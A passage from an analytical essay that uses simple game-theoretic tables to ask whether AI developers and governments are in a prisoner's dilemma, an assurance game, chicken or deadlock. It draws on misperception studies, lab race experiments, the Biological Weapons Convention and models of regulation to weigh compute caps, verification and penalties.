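This range is wide enough to change which game the players are in. In Papenhausen's model, a 15% probability of doom makes mutual restraint stable if doom is at least about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. At 5%, doom has to be at least 19 times as bad. A government that thinks doom is ten times as bad is in an assurance game if it puts the probability at 15% and in a prisoner's dilemma if it puts it at 5%.

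The researchers who answer surveys don't decide whether to race, but some of the people who do have also expressed alarm. In 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Signing shows that they considered the danger serious, or wanted to seem to. The statement gave no probability of extinction and didn't compare the danger with the disadvantage of falling behind.

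Polls also show public concern about AI. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, and report that about 60% supported the six-month pause. In another poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues interpret such findings, along with expert statements and government actions, as a sign that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a moratorium more stable.

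These majorities would be stronger evidence about which game is being played if the pollsters had mentioned a rival. People who want nobody to build superintelligence prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, as players of both games do, but they may disagree about what their own country should do if China stopped or if it carried on. Pollsters could ask these two questions, which matter most, and at least learn what voters think. Voters can also change a government's payoffs by penalizing it for ignoring them.

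### When each side misjudges the other

Even knowing exactly what each side prefers wouldn't show how the race will go, because each side acts on what it believes about the other. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, the psychologist Scott Plous (1985) proposed that the Cold War nuclear arms race was a "perceptual dilemma" in which each superpower preferred mutual disarmament but thought the other would most like to arm alone. On this account, the two sides saw different payoff tables, and both tables were wrong.

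The running example can reproduce this if A and B both expect a shared harm of c = 25 but each thinks the other expects only 10.

Table 29. A perceptual dilemma in the running example

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's real payoffs | 51 | 60 | 35 | 19 | Assurance game |
| What its rival thinks they are | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A expects B to race whatever A does, so A races, and B races for the same reason. Each gets 35 when it could have had 60. Each sees the other racing, which seems to confirm its expectation.

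A partial mistake can also lead A to race. If A thinks there is only a 50% chance that B is careful, A will race even if it is certain that every careful rival would hold back, because it needs to be 64% confident that B will hold back. Even if A learns that B is careful, it may still race if it believes that B misjudges A, because it will then expect B to race out of fear.

Plous based his argument on a survey of the US Senate and a survey of "surrogate" Soviet elites, people who stood in for the Soviet leaders he couldn't question, supplemented by a review of both governments' declarations. This design suits the purpose because it compares one side's preferences with the other side's perception of them. But the evidence about what Soviet leaders preferred is indirect, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to make the same statements as the senators and the two governments.

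Evangelista's documents show that anyone who relied on American declarations in 1955 would have mistaken deadlock for a more hopeful game. His study doesn't refute Plous, because it covers an earlier decade and the executive branch instead of the Senate, but it does mean that the case for a perceptual dilemma needs more evidence than public declarations.

A second study, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (Plous, 1987), tested what to do if the diagnosis is right. It compared two strategies in both a prisoner's dilemma and a perceptual dilemma. One strategy matched whatever the participant did, and the other cooperated unconditionally at first and then started matching. Matching alone kept the competition going in both games. Opening with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma.

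Unilateral restraint can therefore test which game the players are in, as well as signal goodwill. In the running example, a side that holds back for one round while its rival races gets 19 instead of 35, a loss of 16. If the rival then holds back too, the first side gets 60 instead of 35 in each later round. If the rival keeps racing, the first side has lost 16 but has some evidence that it faces a prisoner's dilemma. An AI developer could risk such a test only while a single round was unlikely to decide the race.

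Repeating the survey for AI would be fairly simple in principle. Researchers could ask officials and executives in both countries to rank the four outcomes, then to guess how the other side would rank them. A large gap between one side's actual rankings and the other side's guesses would suggest a perceptual dilemma. The answers should be confidential, since respondents would otherwise have the same incentives as an executive speaking publicly at Davos.

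### Simulated races

Role-playing games let people make decisions that real leaders haven't yet faced. Between 2020 and 2024, facilitators ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, in which participants act for companies and governments that are developing advanced AI. Such games can reveal moves that a two-by-two table omits. But when a participant playing China's leader breaks an agreement, that shows what the participant thinks China would do, and may repeat the misperception that Plous described. The designers also influence the result when they set the rewards for racing and how often it ends in disaster.

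Laboratory experiments have clearer rules and real incentives. In the AI race that Domingos and Han designed for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, describe the rules in detail:

- Safe development moves a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5.
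- The race lasts at least five rounds. From then on, it has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average length is nine.
- The player who is ahead at the end wins 100, and tied players split the prize.
- A winner then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability is a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development.

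In each round, a player also gets 2.4 for racing alone, 2.0 if both race, 1.0 if both restrain and 0.6 for restraining alone. Racing is better whatever the other does, and both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so the payoffs of a single round form a deadlock. In the formula for larger groups, the players divide a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and each player who restrains loses 1. Mutual racing is better because the players divide the same benefit without that loss. With five players, each player's payoff per round would be −0.2 if all restrained and 0.8 if all raced.

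The players' only reason to hold back is the private risk of a setback. Only winners face this risk, so a player who finishes behind keeps its earnings no matter how often it cut corners.

The next table, which is not from either study, shows how this affects the whole race. It assumes nine rounds in which each player makes the same choice every time.

Table 30. One player's expected payoffs over nine rounds

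| Maximum risk of a setback | T | R | P | S | Apparent game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

The higher risks seem to create an assurance game only because the table covers only players who make the same choice in every round. Against a rival that is always safe, one unsafe round is enough to finish ahead and take the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, being unsafe in one of nine rounds carries only a 10% chance of a setback. The expected payoff is then about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe. A player who was sure that the other would stay safe would therefore do better by being unsafe once.

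The experiment doesn't test the claim that AI developers are in an assurance game, because that claim depends on a shared disaster, and the laboratory race doesn't include one.

Its results are still some evidence of how people react to rivals. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no clear difference to how participants behaved, although an evolutionary model of the game predicts that the most successful strategy would change from an unsafe opening to a safe one. In exploratory analyses, participants answered unsafe choices with unsafe choices, and their later unsafe choices were also linked to whether they were ahead or behind and to their own first choice. An assurance player would answer an unsafe move with another, but so would a player punishing cheating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

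In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reran the race with language models as the players, in groups of two to five. They first checked whether the models understood the game, and found that models that recalled the rules well sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or changing how it had to express its choice, could change what it did even though the rules stayed the same. The seven models also differed widely in how they responded to risk and to their opponents. The models' choices are therefore poor evidence about how people running AI companies would behave.

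An experiment that tested the assurance claim more closely would make any unsafe choice endanger both players, and would tell one player that the other had already chosen the safe option. The experimenter would still set the payoffs, so the result would show how people behave in an assurance game, not whether OpenAI or the Chinese government is in one.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a project to build test scenarios for AI models, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to match 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks to six standard games. The model classified 604 of them as involving strategic interaction between several parties. It assigned each of these to about three games on average, partly because its instructions encouraged it to include every plausible game. But two people who read 30 of the finished scenarios, without seeing the payoffs, agreed on the game in 26 cases.

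The finished scenarios were easier to classify because each one specifies how the parties rank the outcomes. In a scenario about autonomous weapons, a defence minister says the best outcome is to press ahead while the rival holds back, which helps make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the minister and the rival had both preferred mutual limits to that advantage, it would have been an assurance game, even with the same weapons and fears.

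## What goes wrong when the game is misread

The evidence rarely settles which game two rivals are in, so people who design a compute cap have to guess. Some wrong guesses cost more than others. Suppose A and B are considering four versions of the same cap:

- **Verification without penalties.** Monitors find out who is complying, and nothing else follows.
- **Verification with penalties.** A side that races expects to lose 20.
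- **An unconditional pause.** A stops whatever B does, and B can see it.
- **A threat.** A announces that it will race unless B stops. B then chooses. If B races, A carries out the threat, and if B stops, A does whatever suits A.

The next table uses the payoffs of the running example, with k = 16. The shared harm c is 10 in the prisoner's dilemma and 25 in the assurance game. In chicken, c is 10 and a second racer adds another 20. For the case without a cap, the table assumes that players of the assurance game expect each other to race, and that players of chicken can't tell who will give way.

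Table 31. Versions of a compute cap in three games (A's payoff first)

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50, 50 | 35, 35 | 44.4 each on average |
| Verification without penalties | 50, 50 | 60, 60 | 66, 34 or 34, 66 |
| Verification with penalties | 60, 60 | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| A pauses unconditionally | 34, 66 | 60, 60 | 34, 66 |
| A threatens to race unless B stops | 50, 50 | 60, 60 | 66, 34 |
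| Common standard, publicly announced | 50, 50 | 60, 60 if it reassures both, otherwise 35, 35 | 44.4 each on average |

In chicken, with verification alone, the first side to break the cap gets 66, because the other does better to accept 34 than to race too and get 30. A's threat to race unless B stops changes B's choice only in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, it fails because B knows that A would race even if B stopped. In the assurance game, A would race anyway if B did. If both sides make the threat in chicken, both race and get 30.

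The announced standard is most effective in a pure coordination game. If A and B have already decided to keep the cap and only need to count operations in the same way, the announcement gives each its best payoff, 1, and monitors, penalties and threats can't improve on that.

Penalties work in all three columns, but insisting on them is risky because great powers may refuse to accept them. If the talks then collapse, each side forgoes 10 in the prisoner's dilemma and 25 in the assurance game, where both would have complied without penalties.

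### Racing against a rival that would have stopped

A government that mistakes an assurance game for a prisoner's dilemma races because it assumes its rival will race. The rival then races in response, which seems to confirm the assumption, as in Plous's perceptual dilemma.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a version of this reasoning that has already affected policy. It traces how officials and AI companies came to treat regulation as a strategic disadvantage because they believed each extra month of speed adds more to national security than any oversight could. A country that drops its safety rules for this reason looks to its rival like one that would never have kept to a cap.

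The same mistake can also prevent a treaty that both sides want. Suppose the largest penalty anyone will accept is 8. An adviser who assumes a prisoner's dilemma calculates that inspectors must catch more than 75% of violations, since the gain from cheating is 6. If no inspection scheme is that good, the adviser recommends against signing. But if the game is really an assurance game and each side is 50% confident in the other, monitors that catch 22% of violations in time are enough.

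Katzke and Futerman think that states would accept some loss of secrecy for a treaty on superintelligence because the benefit is so large. They add that fairly simple steps could limit the loss, such as separating the data centres that might train a superintelligence from those that run military AI. An adviser who demands near-perfect inspections is asking states to accept a greater loss, because more intrusive inspections reveal more secrets.

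Dasdan (2025) defends the prisoner's dilemma reading in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, arguing that racing is the dominant choice in AI and that states can't verify restraint. He compares controlling AI with earlier arms control in eight respects, including how easily newcomers can enter the field and how far military and civilian uses overlap, and finds AI harder to control in all of them. His empirical case is the Russia-Ukraine war, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons.

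The comparison gives good reasons to expect trouble with enforcement. But the drone war doesn't show that racing is dominant, because neither army faced an enemy that had stopped using drones. Dasdan cites a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, on how states that arm for defence alarm each other, and takes it to describe states that arm whatever others do. Katzke and Futerman cite the same article for the trust dilemma.

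A better defence of the pessimists is that trusting the wrong rival may be a worse mistake than racing needlessly. It could leave a government behind for good, whereas a needless race leaves it level with its rival.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The opposite mistake is to treat a prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game and sign a cap that only an honest party will keep. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 looks like a clear case. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the British draft provided for on-site inspections and a ban on research, and that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It grew to 40 to 50 facilities, and some of its plants could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological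 agents within a year.

The Americans probably did not misread the game, though. Cross (2021) writes that US officials thought Moscow unlikely to accept any on-site inspections, and that the American negotiator called the convention a "gentleman's agreement". Their choice was probably between a treaty without inspections and no treaty.

The United States had also announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969, well before the treaty. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that it had concluded the weapons lacked military usefulness. If so, it was playing harmony, because restraint was its best choice whatever Moscow did, and it gave up little by signing. It did risk a false sense of security, since NATO countries were poorly prepared to defend themselves against the agents that Soviet scientists were developing.

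Soviet preferences are harder to establish. The general in charge of biological warfare, Yefim Smirnov, probably told his colleagues that the Americans had secretly moved their programme to companies and universities. American agencies had encouraged that belief. After the 1969 announcement, a double agent kept telling Moscow until mid-1971 that the United States still had a covert programme. A Soviet leader who believed the Americans were already racing could have expanded the Soviet programme even in an assurance game.

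Leitenberg interviewed former officials and scientists and concluded that the disinformation had not affected the decision. Zilinskas also describes a motive that fits the prisoner's dilemma better, which was to gain superiority over the United States with weapons that no adversary knew about and so could not defend against. He lists the good prospects for secrecy among six factors behind the decision. But the documents from the time are still classified, and much of his account of the internal debate is a reconstruction.

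The people in that account also wanted different things from the programme. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern biology and found he could get it through weapons. Former colleagues credited him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, but one weapon would bring full support. A rival's restraint would not have satisfied that motive.

The convention therefore shows that a ban without inspections doesn't stop a government that wants to cheat. It doesn't show that a stricter treaty was available. Nor does it show that trust made the Soviet Union cheat, because the Soviet Union decided to cheat before the signing.

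The events after the discovery are better evidence about the prisoner's dilemma. A senior Soviet scientist defected in October 1989. Leitenberg reports that American and British leaders and diplomats raised the programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, but detection without a penalty did not get it shut down. Later, the United States and the European Union paid to convert the programme's nominally civilian facilities, which gave outsiders access to them and assurance that their work was legitimate, but the three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

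### When retaliation becomes escalation

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a side that catches its rival racing protects itself by racing too, which raises its payoff from 34 to 50. In chicken, the same response lowers its payoff from 34 to 30, so a government that thinks it is enforcing a cap helps bring about the outcome both sides fear most. A false alarm that sets off a round of mutual racing also does more damage in chicken, where each side loses 30, compared with 10 in the prisoner's dilemma.

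In chicken, once the cap has been broken, the injured side would rather give way than carry out a threat to race forever, and its rival knows this. People who favour retaliation can reply that the threat would deter better in chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma if both sides believed it, because mutual racing is so bad. Restraint would then hold as long as the discount factor was at least 6/36, or about 0.17, compared with 0.375 in the prisoner's dilemma.

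A safer penalty in chicken is for the side that broke the cap to hold back for one round while the other races, after which both return to the cap. If A breaks the cap, it gets 66 and then 34 instead of 60 twice, so A gains nothing by cheating if the discount factor is at least 6/26, or about 0.23. B gains from imposing this penalty, and A does better by accepting it than by racing against B. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would refuse the penalty because it could get 50 by racing.

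### Stalled standards and pointless talks

When A and B disagree about whose test to use, a mediator who sees only a coordination problem may announce one test and expect both to adopt it. The side that would have to switch refuses, and the mediator may conclude that that side never wanted a standard.

In the earlier example, each side gets 50 per round while they disagree. Once they agree, the side whose test they use gets 60 and the other gets 56. A side that holds out loses 6 per round compared with conceding, but if it wins, it gains an extra 4 in every round afterwards. It therefore recovers the loss from one round of stalemate after a round and a half, so both sides have a reason to hold out for longer when the standard is meant to last for years. If the side whose test prevails transfers 2 to the other, each gets 58 whichever test they choose. The dispute is then a pure coordination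 problem, and an announcement can settle it. The mediator's original approach is still reasonable when the difference between the tests is too small to be worth a delay.

Deadlock is the only case where no version of the cap helps. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, two firms facing a hazard of 0.3 get 0.43 each by racing and 0.40 by pacing. Both would refuse a cap with real penalties but gladly sign one without them. Talks sometimes change what the parties want, but then the wording of the agreement is the wrong thing to work on. Evidence that the hazard was 0.9 would make pacing better for both firms, since racing would then be worth only 0.34. A government could impose a cap on two companies in deadlock if the public wanted one, but nobody can impose one on two great powers.

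### Races in which regulation does harm

Regulators can also misread a race between companies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model that the 2021 pledge scheme builds on. In this model, unsafe work is faster but risks a setback that wipes out a developer's gains, and developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

When the prize is close and much larger than the income earned along the way, the model reduces to four payoffs. Suppose the prize averages 100 per round when the race is run at the safe speed, and unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each per round. If the risk of a setback is p, a lone unsafe developer gets 150(1 − p), two unsafe developers get 75(1 − p) each, and a lone safe developer gets almost nothing. The names of the games in the table do not come from Han and colleagues.

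Table 32. The 2019 model as a one-shot game

| Risk of a setback | T | R | P | S | Game | Effect of enforcing safety on the developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 50 | 60 | 0 | Deadlock | Makes them worse off |
| 50% | 75 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Makes them better off |
| 70% | 45 | 50 | 22.5 | 0 | Assurance game, required confidence 82% | Makes them better off |
| 90% | 15 | 50 | 7.5 | 0 | Assurance game, required confidence 18% | None, because safe work spreads anyway |

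As the risk rises, the game changes from deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma at 33% and to an assurance game at 67%. Safe work starts to spread by itself at 78%, where a developer needs only 50% confidence that others will work safely. The range in which Han and colleagues recommend regulation therefore contains two games, and a rule that only reassured developers would be enough in the upper part, where the game is assurance, but not in the lower part.

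The advice also depends on how far away the prize is. If it is so distant that developers care mainly about income along the way, safe work becomes the norm, even at some low levels of risk where faster work would benefit everyone in the race. In those cases, regulators would do better to encourage risk-taking. When the prize is near, adding developers widens the range of cases that need regulation, because a single unsafe developer is enough to win.

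The boundaries stay the same in a close race if the participants share the setback, but they would shift if a catastrophe harmed the participants far more than the prize would benefit them.

Regulators seldom know the risk of a new technology before people use it, which is why Han and colleagues made their pledges voluntary. In their model, most developers decline to pledge when the risk is low and most work safely when it is high, so the regulator doesn't have to know the risk in advance. This advantage disappears if a single developer that declines to pledge can endanger everybody.

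*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) casts some doubt on policies that work by making developers more aware of their own risk. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict who would choose unsafe work. Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. That may well be right, but every pair competed under the same rules, so the experiment didn't test whether less pressure leads to safer choices.

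### Choosing a policy without knowing the game

Suppose B knows whether the shared harm is 10 or 25, but A doesn't. A puts the probability of an assurance game at 50%. If A races, B races too, and A gets 50 if the harm is 10 or 35 if it is 25, an average of 42.5. If A pauses unconditionally, it gets 34 or 60 respectively, an average of 47. Pausing is better as long as the probability of an assurance game is above 16/41, or about 39%.

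A can improve on this by agreeing to a cap that it leaves if monitors catch B cheating. If the monitors catch half of all violations in time, A averages 42 in the prisoner's dilemma and 60 in the assurance game, or 51 overall. This kind of cap is better than racing if the probability of an assurance game is above 24%.

Holding out for penalties gives A a payoff of 60 if the talks succeed and 42.5 if they fail and both sides race. Holding out is better than accepting the weaker cap only if the talks have more than a 49% chance of success. If the weaker cap would still be available after the talks failed, A would lose only time by asking for penalties first.

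These results depend heavily on how much A would lose by falling behind. If A's payoff for restraining alone in the prisoner's dilemma were −50 instead of 34, an unconditional pause would be worthwhile only if the probability of an assurance game were above 80%. The possibility of such a large loss is the pessimists' best argument, and it is also a reason to start with steps that A could reverse before the loss became permanent.

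Some measures help in more than one game, so A can adopt them before it knows which one it is in. Reducing the first-mover advantage is the most versatile. If the rivals agreed to share the prize and k fell from 16 to 8, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, but the required confidence would be 80%. In the original assurance game, the required confidence would fall from 64% to 32%, and chicken would become harmony. It would be difficult to make the winner keep its promise to share.

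Detecting cheating faster makes it less profitable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and makes trust less risky in an assurance game. It helps less in chicken, where a side that can confirm its rival is holding back has more reason to race. It can also backfire when each side is waiting for the other to stop first, or when inspectors learn secrets worth exploiting.

Shared evidence that the danger is greater than the players thought can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and evidence that the danger is small can do the reverse. The evidence has to be shared because in chicken, if only one side becomes more frightened, that side gives way. Even shared evidence may speed up a race if each side thinks that only its rival would be careless.

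### Whether two-by-two games are too crude

Critics can fairly object that a table with two players and two choices leaves out most of what matters. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) raises a similar objection to existing models of AI races, most of which assume an arms race or a winner-take-all contest. Several AI systems may instead prosper side by side, as open and proprietary ones do now. Most race models also leave out users, whose trust can affect how fast developers move.

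Some of this fits easily into the tables. If several developers can prosper, second place is worth more and k is smaller. If users abandon careless companies, T is lower. Other omissions are more serious. A table can't represent a scientist who promotes a weapon to get money for his field, or a firm that slows down for a month to see whether its rival follows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, letting firms respond to each other made pacing possible in what would otherwise have been a prisoner's dilemma. A two-by-two game therefore shouldn't be used to set the size of a penalty or the date of a pause.

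The tables are more useful for finding contradictions. Someone might argue that a treaty is useless because China would race whatever the United States did, and also that an all-out American effort would persuade China to give up. The first claim implies that if the United States races, China would rather race than hold back, and the second implies that it would rather hold back.
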